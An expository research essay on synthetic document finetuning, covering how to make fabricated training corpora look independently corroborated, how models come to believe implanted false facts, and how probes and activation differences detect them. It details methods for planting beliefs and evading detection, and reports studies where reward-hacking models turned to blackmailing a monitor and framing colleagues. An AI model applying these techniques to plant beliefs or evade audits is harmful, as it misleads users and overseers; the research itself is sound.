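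A model would also need to be able to use this information itself. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had learned its facts in two stages and trained it to report which stage a name came from. It was right about 80% of the time on names left out of that extra training. They leave open whether any model uses this information without being trained to.

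## Why many documents from one source count as few witnesses

Passing mentions, disputes and later dates make synthetic documents more varied, but the documents still share a source. All 40,000 documents about Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring would come from the same six paragraphs. A reader who treated them as 40,000 separate reports would badly overestimate the evidence.

### What makes agreement count

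In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered how several unreliable witnesses can be convincing together. He pointed out, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, that a false witness could tell any of a great many stories. So if witnesses who have never spoken to each other all tell the same one, it is probably true. But if they agreed on the story beforehand, they would tell it whether or not it was true. Lewis compared this kind of agreement to a novel, which can be perfectly coherent without being evidence of anything.

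Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, turn this idea into a definition. Two sources are independent if, once you know whether a claim is true, hearing one source's report doesn't change what you expect from the other. Each source has a probability p of reporting the claim if it is true and q of reporting it if it is false. A perfect source has p = 1 and q = 0, while for a source that just tosses a coin, p and q are equal. If the claim started with probability a, and n independent sources all report it, its probability becomes:

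a ÷ (a + (1 − a)(q/p)^n)

Suppose Dr. Marconi's effect starts with a 1% chance of being real, and each journalist is twice as likely to report it if it's real. One report raises the probability to 2%, five raise it to 24%, and ten raise it to 91%.

Now suppose p is 60% and q is 30%, but the second journalist sometimes copies the first without checking. The first journalist has already reported the effect. The table shows how much more likely the second report is if the effect is real than if it isn't.

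| Chance that the second journalist copies | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.23 |
| 90% | 1.03 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A ratio of 1 means the second report adds nothing. Agreement therefore supports a claim only to the extent that the sources could have disagreed. Olsson (2002) argues in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that partial dependence weakens the effect of agreement without removing it.

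Witnesses need some individual credibility as well as independence. Olsson proves that, under the usual definition of independence, if no single report raises the probability of a claim, any number of independent reports will leave it unchanged. This refutes the philosopher Laurence BonJour's argument that agreement among independent witnesses could make a claim credible even if none of them had any credibility alone.

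Synthetic documents fail on both counts. The pipeline writes them whether or not the fact is true, so p and q are equal. What one document says about the fact also predicts very well what the next will say. Someone who knew how the corpus was made would learn nothing about traders from it. A reader who didn't know would have to judge from the texts how many separate sources they represent.

### Counting effective witnesses

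Survey statisticians have a way to do this kind of count. A pollster who interviews 20 people on one street learns less than one who interviews 20 people across the country, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Suppose n answers each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, where 0 means that the answers are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent answers has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent answers:

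m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 20 neighbours count as about 7 people. The same formula gives these results for documents:

| Correlation | 100 documents count as | 40,000 documents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 976 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number of documents never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.1, the first 100 documents count as about 9 witnesses, and the other 39,900 add less than one more. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources with correlated errors in their estimates and also found that the upper limits tend to be remarkably low.

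This is only an analogy for a synthetic corpus. The formula applies to averages of numerical answers, nobody has measured ρ for such a corpus, and a corpus probably has no single value of it. If Dr. Marconi's effect is false, every document that asserts it makes the same error, which corresponds to a correlation of 1 and a single witness. But a coffee machine brand that the writing model makes up for one document may be unrelated to anything in the others.

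The closest measurements come from language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on about 50 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Asking one model repeatedly is even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

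Using several models to write the documents may help less than a designer expects. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Judging answers is a different task from writing documents, so the exact figures don't carry over.

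Using different writing models would also leave the main source of dependence in place, because every document would still draw on the same universe context. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes two doctors who give the same diagnosis. They may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. Each of these makes their opinions correlated, but they are different problems, and a single correlation figure doesn't show which one is present. In a synthetic corpus, the universe context corresponds to the shared test results, the writing model to the similar training, and documents written as replies to one another to doctors who talk to each other.

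More variety isn't always better, either. Pilditch and colleagues discuss a result about measuring instruments of uncertain quality. Testing with a second instrument normally adds more evidence than repeating the test with the first. But repeated positive results from one instrument can show that it isn't just producing noise, and sometimes that benefit is larger. By the same reasoning, a reader might come to trust a trade magazine that covered Dr. Marconi's effect steadily for years, so a corpus could reasonably include a few recurring publications among many that appear only once.

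### How a common source shows

One universe context can produce a very large number of documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) derived 11 key facts from one universe context to train a model to produce a chosen marker in its answers. Each fact had 75 document types and each type had 40 ideas, for 33,000 ideas in all. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote between one and ten documents for each idea. If every number from one to ten was equally likely, one model wrote about 180,000 documents from one description.

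*Shallow Beliefs* divided the work among three Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the universe context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the document types, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the documents. The researchers also filtered the types and ideas for diversity. But one model still wrote all the final text, and models from one developer may share habits.

One such habit is reusing certain names. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research found 439,000 occurrences of "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data. The universe context for Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring also has a Dr. Chen, though the surname is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

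A repeated name can reveal that many documents came from one source. Suppose each of 40,000 documents includes one minor character, and the writing model calls that character Sarah Chen 2% of the time. The corpus will have about 800 Sarah Chens, including nurses, fund managers and hotel guests. If one real person in 100,000 had that name, 40,000 independent writers describing different people would probably not mention a single Sarah Chen. One document with a Sarah Chen in it looks normal, so a designer who checks documents one at a time will miss the problem.

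Apollo's researchers used two remedies. They added a section to the prompt listing things to leave out of the documents, such as overused names and phrases. They also put randomly generated names into the prompts so the writing model didn't have to supply its own.

A list of banned names stops only the overuse that somebody has noticed, and a model that can't use its most common name may switch to its second most common. Choosing names at random avoids this, but the names have to suit the characters, so a retired Swiss broker and a student in Manila should not be given names from the same list.

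Random names can also be used only for minor characters, because Elena Marconi has to be the same person throughout. The corpus then has a few people who appear in thousands of documents and thousands who appear in only one. Writing about a real discovery would also include many people who appear in more than one document but far fewer than thousands, such as a doctoral student who worked on three of the papers or a reporter who covered the subject for a decade. A designer could invent a few hundred such people and assign each to a handful of documents.

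Details are likely to follow the same pattern. A detail from the universe context, such as the 14 million trades, can turn up anywhere in the corpus, but one that the writing model makes up for a single document usually won't appear again. In real coverage, five reporters might all mention that the projector broke during Dr. Marconi's first talk, because they were all in the room. To imitate this, a designer could write short accounts of particular events and use each one in only a few documents.

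### One-way references

Synthetic documents can easily cite one another. A trade magazine can quote Dr. Marconi's paper, and a textbook can cite the magazine. Synthetic documents can also cite real institutions, but those institutions' pages will not mention the fact. The synthetic corpus might refer to the Oxford analysis 5,000 times, while Oxford's real annual reports, staff pages and press releases never mention it. Many Wikipedia hoaxes had a similar weakness.

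A designer could fill the gap with a synthetic annual report from the Oxford institute. If the report covers a year before the model's knowledge cutoff, the training data may already contain the real one, and the two will not match. A report for a year after the cutoff is safer because the model has seen no real one, but anyone with web access could still look for the real report.

There are three main ways to handle sources.

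| Choice | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a source | A letter to investors from Aurelius Capital | No real record contradicts it | No organic text supports it |
| Borrow a real source | A brain-imaging study from Stanford | Readers already know the institution | The institution's real pages don't mention the study |
| Leave the source unnamed | "Researchers at a European university" | There is nothing specific to check | It connects to nothing and sounds evasive when repeated |

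Many universe contexts mix invented sources with real ones. The one for Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring has an invented hedge fund and two real universities. The one in *Shallow Beliefs* describes an invented project at Anthropic, in which the company trains models that game their tasks so that it can find flaws in how it specifies rewards. Using real organisations also creates a risk outside the experiment, because a model that has learned the documents' claims may give users false information about what those organisations have done.

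In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a special mode in which AI systems are allowed to misbehave, and marked that mode with a newly coined token. They prohibited the model writing the documents from including dates, author names, affiliations, web addresses or citations unless a document would make no sense without them. Any reference to the real world, they said, "will clearly be fabricated" and make the document less realistic.

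A second prompt, used to rewrite the drafts, also removes the names of real people, universities, journals, companies and products, along with phone numbers, street addresses and stock ticker symbols that no real record would confirm. The writing model must keep the laboratory behind each document anonymous, calling it something like "a frontier AI lab" rather than inventing a name.

This suits their subject, because most of the documents are transcripts and logs of an AI system's behaviour, which rarely need citations, and the coined token had no earlier history for the documents to contradict. The same rules would remove Dr. Marconi, Dr. Chen, Oxford, Stanford and Aurelius Capital from the running example, leaving an unnamed researcher whose findings impressed an unnamed fund. Fewer traces would be missing, but the story would be much less persuasive. And if thousands of news stories all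 avoided naming anyone, that would itself be a sign of a common source.

A better rule for most facts would depend on the type of document. Academic papers need references, and a newspaper should name the people it quotes, but a forum post can say "some study I read" without seeming evasive. The designer would then need only a few detailed sources, which other documents could refer to loosely.

### Borrowing methods that model relations

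Documents about a real discovery are connected in ways that a list of key facts doesn't capture. Two methods from research on training data might produce more of these connections, though neither was designed to disguise implanted facts.

*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025) introduced EntiGraph, a method for teaching a model the contents of a small collection of real texts. A language model lists the important people, places, things and ideas in a text, then writes about how they relate, two or three at a time. The researchers turned 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. They trained Llama 3 8B on the result and asked it questions about the originals. Without access to the originals, it achieved 80% of the improvement that access would have given. Paraphrasing the originals worked much less well, and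 adding more paraphrases soon stopped helping much.

If a designer extracted twelve entities from the universe context for Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring, they would have 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Some would suggest connections that nobody had planned. Aurelius Capital and Stanford, for example, might lead to a student newspaper story about a graduate who joined the fund. The designer could also add real entities, such as a Zurich tram line or a brand of charting software, and pair them with the invented ones.

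EntiGraph's output would need rewriting because it discusses the source text. One passage explains how enamel and fluoride interact "within the context of" an article about dentistry. People who mention a hedge fund don't usually discuss its role in a universe context, so a designer would have to use each relation as the idea for a document, which a model would then write separately.

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns its connections from real text instead. To get more out of limited pretraining data, the team found pairs of real documents on similar subjects, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trained a model to write one document given the other. They then gave this model documents from the original collection and used its output as extra training data. On average, the largest model they trained with this extra data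 got 58% of the improvement on question-answering tests that it would have got from up to 20 times as much real text.

The new documents are more than paraphrases. The method used a forum thread about coffeehouses in San Diego to produce an essay about espresso machines and an article comparing the city's cafés with New York's. A story about Dr. Marconi might lead to a trader's code for testing the effect, or a complaint about the price of her conference. The links between documents would follow patterns in real writing, so the designer wouldn't have to think of them.

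But the method gives the designer little control. In the largest version, 6% of the new documents were unrelated to their source document, and 6.5% contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Some errors about Aurelius Capital might pass for sloppy reporting, but others might contradict the implanted fact.

Better links would not make the documents independent either. The researchers explain their method with a simplified model in which related documents come from a shared concept and are independent of each other once that concept is known. Bovens and Hartmann define independent sources in the same way, but with the truth of the claim in place of the concept. Documents about Dr. Marconi could fit the researchers' model perfectly, with the universe context as the concept. They would then be independent accounts of the universe context, but that would give no reason to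 think the universe context is true.

### Consistency against independence

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) lists consistency between documents among the common aims of related work, and a single source helps achieve it. The bug in Wang and colleagues' pipeline showed that contradictions can weaken belief. But sharing a source also makes the documents dependent.

A designer could make the documents less correlated by using more than one universe context. Suppose 20 people each wrote a universe context without seeing the others, and a model produced 2,000 documents from each. If documents from the same context had a correlation of 0.1 and documents from different contexts had none, each batch would count as about 10 witnesses and the whole corpus as about 200. If all 40,000 documents came from one universe context, they would count as about 10.

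The 20 versions would also disagree about who discovered the effect, when, and how large it was. If the designer edited them until they matched, the edited version would become a new common source. Leaving some differences would make the details look more independent but could weaken belief in the implanted fact. Neither choice would add independent support for the central claim, because the designer has to tell all 20 writers to include it.

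## What experiments show about realism and belief

The calculations about silence and shared sources assume a careful reader, but a language model in training may never compare one document with another. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post about training AI systems on synthetic texts, argues that models will notice fabrications anyway, because nothing else in the training data refers to the synthetic texts and models are good at working out where a passage came from. The post therefore predicts that models will learn differently from real and fabricated documents.

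If so, a model should believe a fact more when its documents look organic. Most experiments so far suggest that this look matters little. But these experiments changed individual documents and left out the traces that surround a real fact, so they are only indirect evidence about the corroboration gap.

### Consistency, directness and realism

Slocum and colleagues started one experiment with a poor corpus. Its documents sometimes contradicted the universe context, referred to the fact only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing such as "[Name Here]". They then had Anthropic's model Claude make several separate revisions of the original documents, each focused on a different feature.

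Greater consistency and directness strengthened belief substantially, while realism mattered much less. In the running example, a revision for consistency might correct an article that dated Dr. Marconi's discovery to 2016. A revision for directness might replace "new thinking about trader psychology" with a plain statement that traders drift towards Fibonacci levels. A revision for realism might fill in a reporter's name.

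This looks discouraging for imitating organic text, since passing mentions are indirect by design and disputes over details are a kind of inconsistency. However, the inconsistencies in this experiment were mistakes that no other document acknowledged. A reader can make sense of two experts who disagree about the size of an effect more easily than of an article that contradicts all the others for no reason.

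The experiment also tested only the realism of individual documents. Removing a placeholder improves the page it was on, but it doesn't add a mention of Dr. Marconi to a document about something else. Wikipedia hoaxes already looked respectable on the page, but they could be detected from the links and mentions around them. The experiment did not test anything comparable to those links and mentions.

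### Real, invented and missing institutions

The same team had Claude make small changes to how credible the documents in their finished corpus looked. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with famous real ones, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility. Belief was about the same in all three.

Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. The drop was clearest when the researchers showed the model a true and a false universe context and asked which was more likely. Those contexts are full of technical language, and a model trained on plain prose might be less able to connect them with what it had learned. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

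Invented, borrowed and unnamed sources therefore probably differ little in their effect on belief. A corpus designer can choose between them on other grounds, such as the risk of teaching a model false claims about a real university.

Models do respond to authority when evidence appears in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues gave models the full true or false universe context in several ways. Models changed their answers least when the context was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Users who presented it with more confidence and authority changed the answers more, and invented web pages returned by a search tool changed them most. Authority therefore seems to matter much more when a model reads a document in a prompt than when it trains on one.

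### Learning which sources to trust

The best evidence that training can make a model favour reliable sources comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and trained the small open model Pythia 2.8B on questions and answers about the aliases. Other lines of training text defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags, which represented two sources.

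Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might link an alias to Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in Britain.

In a second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Both tags now introduced correct definitions, but nothing in the training data indicated this. In testing, the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The model had learned the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came only from how much it used each kind.

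In a version of the experiment where each tag was accurate for 95% of the aliases, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition matched the answers it had trained on.

One result doesn't fit a simple account of trust. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages of training. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. If the same holds for ordinary text, avoiding signs of a bad source would help a designer more than adding signs of a good one.

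The experiment differs from the credibility test in several ways.

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Sign of reliability | A random tag on every definition | Names, affiliations and technical language |
| How the model could learn what it meant | Direct training on accurate and inaccurate definitions | Whatever it had picked up in pretraining |
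| Text about each fact | A one-line definition | 40,000 documents |
| Effect on learning | Small | None clear, except for technical language |

The results are compatible. A model trained on 40,000 documents about one fact may believe it so firmly that a small difference in trust no longer shows. The documents in the credibility test also had the same machine-written style whichever names they contained, so a model that assessed sources by style would have treated them alike.

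Source cues may also matter more when documents disagree. In the experiments with conflicting biographies, models favoured the version written like a newspaper. A standard synthetic corpus contains no rival versions, but adding dissent could make credibility matter again, because the model would have to settle on one of several figures.

The effect of reliability was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It could be even stronger in today's models. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data, and nobody has shown that a model learns to distrust synthetic documents in the same way.

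### Models can tell that the documents are synthetic

Slocum and colleagues also asked models how machine-written the training documents looked. Before any finetuning, Llama 3.3 70B rated 40 documents for each fact. Training on the documents changed the model's beliefs even though it had rated those for most facts as highly synthetic, often almost as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning to that effect.

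Models rated documents about their own implanted facts as more realistic after training. One model was trained on the false claim that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022, when they had voted to keep them. It rated documents about this claim as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A finetuned model's ratings are therefore not a reliable test of whether its own training corpus looks organic.

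Revision is meant to remove signs of machine writing, but Claude Sonnet 4, the more capable judge, rated revised documents as more synthetic than the drafts. The original Llama model's ratings hardly changed. One round of revision still strengthened the trained model's belief in the implanted facts.

Slocum and colleagues offer two possible explanations: models don't assess realism while they train, or they do but the assessment doesn't affect what they learn. Either way, a designer can't use a model's judgment of how realistic a document is to predict how much the document will change the model's beliefs.

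### Documents that announce they are false

In a more extreme test, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted it into the training data to create a false belief. In another version, they added a summary of which claims were false. The warnings weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. More eye-catching warnings, including one that attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", did no better.

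In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) repeated this on a larger scale. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with several warning sentences and trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on the resulting text. Before training, the model's answers agreed with the claims 2.5% of the time.

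| Training documents | Answers that agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| The claim, with no warning | 92.4% |
| The claim, with warnings before and after the document | 88.6% |
| The claim, with warnings that also give the true version | 39.9% |
| Denials within the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win" | 0% and 7% for the two claims tested |

Warnings barely weakened belief even in absurd claims, unlike in the earlier study. Mayne and colleagues had changed the document pipeline in ways they thought made it more effective, which may explain some of the difference.

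The model could understand the warnings. When it read the same documents in a prompt, only 15.3% of its answers agreed with the claims. In a separate experiment, calling the claims fictional or giving them a 3% chance of being true also failed to stop a smaller model from believing them.

Earlier evidence suggested that models learn little from denials, but here they learned them well when the denial was part of the claim itself. A designer who adds a sceptic writing "Marconi did not discover any such effect" could therefore weaken the implanted belief much more than one who opens the article with a paragraph calling the whole thing a fabrication.

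Even here, a denial could leave an association behind. The 7% came from training on statements that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was not a dentist. When asked an open question, the model said Holloway was not a dentist, but it still filled in "dentist" when given a sentence to complete.

### Why a warning might not help

A model can learn to predict a document labelled as false without coming to believe its contents, but this doesn't usually happen. To test why, Mayne and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3.5 model on documents about an invented eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, with repeated warnings that the eruption was invented. They also included 150 questions about the eruption, with answers that did not support the claim that it had happened.

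The model did not believe in the eruption, yet it learned to predict the documents just as well as a model trained without the questions, so disbelief was compatible with the training text. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the same documents, belief rose quickly.

The researchers conclude that training favours treating claims as true, though they don't know why. They point out that this tendency is evidence against the idea that models learn in pretraining to distrust unreliable sources. If models have such a mechanism, it must be weak or fail to extend to documents with explicit warnings. A mechanism that doesn't respond to explicit warnings seems unlikely to respond to something as subtle as the absence of passing mentions.

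These results all come from finetuning. In the discussion under their post, the researchers agree that lower learning rates or spreading the documents throughout pretraining would be worth testing. Models generally know that Harry Potter is fictional, but many ordinary texts also describe him as a character in a book.

### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found a way to prevent belief in an implanted fact. They trained a model on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt that contained the universe context, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers later removed this prompt, the model no longer treated the fact as true.

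Labelling a conversation as false did not prevent belief in the implanted facts. Placing an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents worked better than a warning. It prevented belief in egregious facts, but not in every kind of fact.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to play a role, and that its ordinary behaviour stayed the same because training changed only the role. Another explanation is that the system prompt already contained the facts, so the model could answer correctly by copying them, without learning them.

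A brief experiment that Mayne and colleagues left out of their paper supports this second explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and a full document in the reply, then trained the model to predict only the reply. The model did not come to believe the claim. They mention no instruction to pretend, so the description alone may have been enough to prevent belief. The practical lesson for designers is to keep summaries of the fact out of any text that comes before a document in training.

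Models finetuned with SDF don't seem to be just pretending to believe the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues compared them with an original model told to pretend to believe the false fact. When a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned the false fact much more often than the finetuned models did, at least for subtle facts and those from before the knowledge cutoff.

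### What the truth probes detected

A model's behaviour can't establish whether it stores an implanted fact the same way as a real one. The stricter probing test by Slocum and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Its probes detected most implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

As controls, the researchers implanted as many true facts as false ones with the same pipeline, and added 20 facts that they did not implant. A probe that labelled everything synthetic as false, or that detected only recently learned material, would have got the implanted true facts wrong.

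When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, probes could use signs of synthetic training. The probes then detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, although they still often classified two of the five as true. They still failed to detect the events from after the cutoff. This suggests that SDF leaves detectable signs of synthetic origin on some facts, in addition to any signs of falsehood.

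To find out what a probe was using, the researchers broke it down into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Some, such as those for conspiracy theories and false geography, were unsurprising. Another responded to far-fetched hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to go round the Moon, and the probe used it as a sign of falsehood. The model may therefore represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions.

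Other features responded to what is normal, typical or cautious. The probe associated these features with truth, perhaps because the synthetic documents had a surprised tone.

The probes may have missed events from after the cutoff because those events have no corroboration gap, or because the model already found them plausible. The two explanations make nearly the same predictions.

| Kind of fact | Organic text in the training data | Plausibility before training | Caught by the probes |
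|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | None, as expected | Highest | None |
| Before cutoff | Reports of the true version | Fairly high | Two of five |
| Subtle | Conflicting technical knowledge | Lower | All |
| Egregious | Overwhelming contrary evidence | Lowest | All |

The events from before the cutoff count slightly against the corroboration explanation, because most escaped detection even though news reports in the training data contradicted them. But five events are too few to say much, and some of the true versions received far more coverage than others.

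Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief by translating a model's activations into words with a tool called a Jacobian lens, then counting words such as "false" and "wrong". They found many such words when the original model processed text that assumed a false fact. In SDF models, they found few such words for the fact the models had been trained on, but still many for other false facts. SDF had apparently removed the model's doubt about one fact without removing its doubt in general.

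This is compatible with the results from the stricter probes, because the lens detects only words connected with falsehood, whereas a probe can use any consistent difference, including one unrelated to belief.

### Traces on unrelated text

SDF also changes how a model processes text unrelated to the implanted fact. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models finetuned on narrow subjects, including 20 made with SDF. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens.

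When the researchers translated the difference into words, the words often revealed the subject of the training. For a small model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the most prominent words included "culinary" and the Korean for "art". The researchers then added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the model began writing about a "Cake Baking Method".

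An AI agent also used these clues to try to work out what a model had trained on. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

The traces show what a model trained on, but not whether that content is false. A model trained only on accurate recipes would presumably show similar traces. But the traces do distinguish an implanted fact from an ordinary one, because a minor finding in behavioural finance would not normally affect how a model processes the opening words of a random web page.

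Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to something all the training documents share. When they removed the difference from a model's activations, the model became worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly eliminated the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well.

Slocum and colleagues found a better balance with a small model by training it on 8,000 synthetic documents and ordinary web pages. This reduced the traces and preserved belief, but training took more computing. The stricter probing test left out ordinary web pages to save computing, so some of what its probes detected might be weaker in a model trained on the standard mix.

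### The line between real and invented things

A model that has learned one falsehood may also become worse at recognising others. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes tests on two small Llama 3 models trained on egregiously false facts. A probe estimated the probability that each of 40 simple statements was true. Before this training, the average estimate for the larger, 8-billion-parameter model was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones.

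Training on one of three false facts reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left it at 0.88 or 0.89. But training on maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so an unusual subject can have a similar effect without any falsehoods. The study did not include a model trained on synthetic documents about true facts, which would have been a better comparison.

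Sutradhar and Roger report a related effect, using a test that Nutter and colleagues devised in 2026. The test prompts a model to say whether something is real or fictional and records the probability it gives to "real". The score is the average for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so a model that separates them perfectly scores 1. The fictional things are either famous, like Hogwarts, or newly invented, like the Ondari River.

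Models trained by SDF on a single fact were worse than the original model at telling new made-up things from real ones. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so the damage was fairly specific.

This makes it harder to interpret a model's belief in Elena Marconi. After training, the model might treat her as real because thousands of documents mention her, or because it has become more likely to accept any unfamiliar name. A designer can check by asking the model about invented economists who appear nowhere in the corpus. If it treats them as real too, its belief in Dr. Marconi is weaker evidence that the documents worked as intended.

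Sometimes a model makes the opposite mistake and treats an implanted fact as fiction. In the discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers recalls training Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often brought up the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as the plot of the film *San Andreas*.

A reader who knew how much people would have written about such a disaster might reach the same conclusion. But the model may have reached it only because the event was implausible and resembled a film described in its training data. The researcher also suspects that the training was too weak, so the case is only suggestive.

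### A belief that did not shape later learning

A model could pass every test of belief and still not use the belief when it learns something new. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a training task without doing what the task was meant to require. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehaviour.

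The researchers wanted to know whether SDF could do the same job in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents in which developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tasks. The training succeeded by the usual measures. The model described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related problems and defended it in debate. It also took a more positive view of its own attempts to cheat.

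Next, they trained the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which encouraged it to cheat. They then scored each model on a range of bad behaviour, including blackmail to stop a monitoring system and framing a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat without any preparation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Training on the synthetic documents first made the behaviour worse, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The line in the prompt still worked for models that had not trained on these documents.

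In another experiment, SDF influenced what models learned from later training. The researchers wrote documents that connected reward hacking with particular ethical views. Models trained on these documents adopted those views when they later learned to cheat. The researchers conclude that SDF can create a new association but has trouble overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

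By that reasoning, Dr. Marconi's effect should influence later training more reliably than an inverse cube law of gravity, because it has fewer of the model's existing beliefs to override. The comparison is loose, since this study implanted an attitude towards a kind of behaviour rather than a discovery or an event.

The study also doesn't show whether more organic documents would have helped, because the researchers did not compare more and less realistic corpora. At least one of its documents did refer to a real event, opening with OpenAI's 2016 demonstration of a boat in a racing game that collected points instead of finishing the race. The old association also rests on a great deal of writing about cheating, and better imitation traces would not remove that writing.

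### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied passing mentions, disputes over details or retrospectives separately from other features. The comparisons of document variety changed many features at once, and the realism tests did not add these traces where they were missing.

The closest thing to a test of dissent is an informal report from a member of Mayne's team, who recalls training a model on a corpus in which half the documents asserted a claim and half contained direct denials. For the more far-fetched claims, belief ended up close to 0%. This is a reason to be careful with denials, but the test didn't cover disagreements in which both sides accept the fact.

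The effect of passing mentions would be fairly easy to isolate. A model could write 12,500 documents about unrelated subjects, then add one detail about the fact to a copy of each. One corpus would combine the edited copies with 4,500 standard documents, and the other would combine the originals with 5,000 standard documents. Under the earlier assumptions about length, both would contain about 2.5 million tokens about the fact and almost the same number of documents. Writing the documents would cost about $35 per fact, plus the cost of inserting the details.

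The effects of disputes and retrospectives would be even simpler to test. A designer could give the same documents either one agreed figure for Aurelius Capital's gain or several competing ones, and could date them all to 2018 or spread them over the following years. Direct questions would probably compare the results poorly, since models trained on standard documents already do well on them. Probes, indirect tasks and tests after later training leave more room for improvement.

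To separate corroboration from plausibility, researchers would need facts that a model finds equally likely beforehand but that, if true, would have left very different amounts of text. The result of a state referendum and a village library's new roof might make such a pair. If models respond to missing traces, adding imitations of those traces should strengthen belief in the referendum result much more than belief in the roof. If both beliefs strengthen equally, the extra documents are probably helping for some other reason, such as variety.

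## Whether the gap can be closed for a model that knows the methods

Researchers publish how they make synthetic documents, and developers train new models on text that includes those publications. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, describe how they generate documents that assume a chosen fact is true, and how they filter them. Future models may therefore know that a corpus designer can fake an organic footprint, and this knowledge could make imitation pointless. The argument has four steps:

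1. A capable model can learn that designers fake footprints.
2. A trace that designers can easily fake is weaker evidence.
3. The model applies this discount to the facts it has learned, including implanted ones.
4. An imitated footprint therefore adds little to belief.

Because the methods are published, models will very likely learn about faking, and simple arithmetic shows how much weight a faked trace loses as evidence. It is doubtful whether models apply this discount to their own beliefs.

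### What faking does to a trace

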